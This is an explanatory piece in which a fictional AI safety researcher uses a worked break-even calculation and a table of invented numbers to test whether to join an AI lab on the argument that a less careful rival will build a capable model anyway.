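Ruth, a fictional researcher, studies AI safety at a university. A company called Northgate offers her three times her salary to help train a faster and more capable model. Northgate's recruiter tells her that a less careful company, Calder, will build such a model anyway.

Ruth writes down the argument's claims. Calder will keep to its schedule whatever Northgate does. The company that launches first will shape how others use and regulate such models for years. Northgate's model would be safer than Calder's. Her work would make Northgate more likely to launch first, and would add little danger of its own.

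She immediately notices that the recruiter has applied "someone else will do it" to Calder but not to her. If Northgate would otherwise hire somebody just as good, her joining does neither harm nor good. Only the difference between her and the next candidate matters. She thinks she would raise Northgate's chance of launching first by 5 percentage points more than that candidate would.

To decide, she adapts the earlier break-even condition. Write $\Delta$ for the increase in Northgate's chance of being first, $r$ and $q$ for the risk of catastrophe from Calder's model and from Northgate's, and $d$ for the danger her own work adds whoever wins. Taking the job lowers the total risk only if

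$$d < \Delta(r - q).$$

The answer depends on facts that the recruiter's sentence leaves out. The table gives two sets, with invented numbers.

| | The argument passes | The argument fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calder's pace | It has already trained its model, and it kept to its schedule when Northgate delayed a launch by four months | Ruth has only the recruiter's word, and Calder postponed its last launch when Northgate did |
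| Risk from each model | Calder 20%, Northgate 10%, and outside testers found large differences in safeguards | Calder 20%, Northgate 18%, and outside testers found little difference |
| Danger her work adds | 0.1 points, because her methods would stay inside Northgate | 0.4 points, because such methods usually reach Calder within months |
| Benefit, $\Delta(r - q)$ | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Her best alternative | A university project that neither company would use | A post with an outside group that tests both companies' models |

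On the first set of facts, the benefit is five times the added danger. Ruth then swaps the actors. A recruiter at Calder could make the same argument but couldn't produce the testers' results, so the claim that Northgate is safer still holds. For the opposing case, she supposes that she has underestimated her future employer's risk and that it is really 16%. The benefit falls to 0.2 points, which is still twice the danger, the minimum she set because of the salary.

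A harder test is to choose as if deciding for many people. Suppose ten researchers accept the same argument. If all ten join Northgate and raise its chance of being first by 30 points, the benefit is 3 points and the added danger is 1 point. But if five of them believe that Calder is the careful company and go there instead, the two groups may cancel each other out, leaving no benefit and the same 1 point of added danger. Ruth's decision is therefore sound only if others can see the evidence about which company is safer, so she asks Northgate to let the testers publish it before she signs.

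Ruth also writes down her predictions, including an 85% chance that Calder will launch by the end of June. She will leave if Northgate launches without the testers' agreement, or if her methods turn up at Calder within six months. She publishes these conditions under her own name and refuses any contract that would stop her from criticising the company. An engineer in another industry, who has seen the premises and the opposing case but not the salary, agrees that the argument holds. Ruth takes the job, but whatever argument she meets later, she won't help to mislead the testers, even to keep Calder from winning.

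On the second set of facts, the same calculation gives a benefit of 0.1 points against an added danger of 0.4. Doubling her estimate of her own importance to Northgate wouldn't change the answer. Calder's earlier delay also suggests that it is watching Northgate, so speeding up Northgate might also speed up Calder. The testing group pays less than Northgate and fewer people will hear about her work there, but the group could make both models safer. She declines Northgate's offer and joins the testing group.

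In practice, Ruth would probably leave half the table blank. Calder wouldn't tell her its schedule, and nobody could estimate the risk of catastrophe to within a few percentage points. The blanks don't prove the recruiter wrong, but it is up to Northgate to fill them in before she accepts, because the job would triple her pay and she can't take back her methods once they spread.
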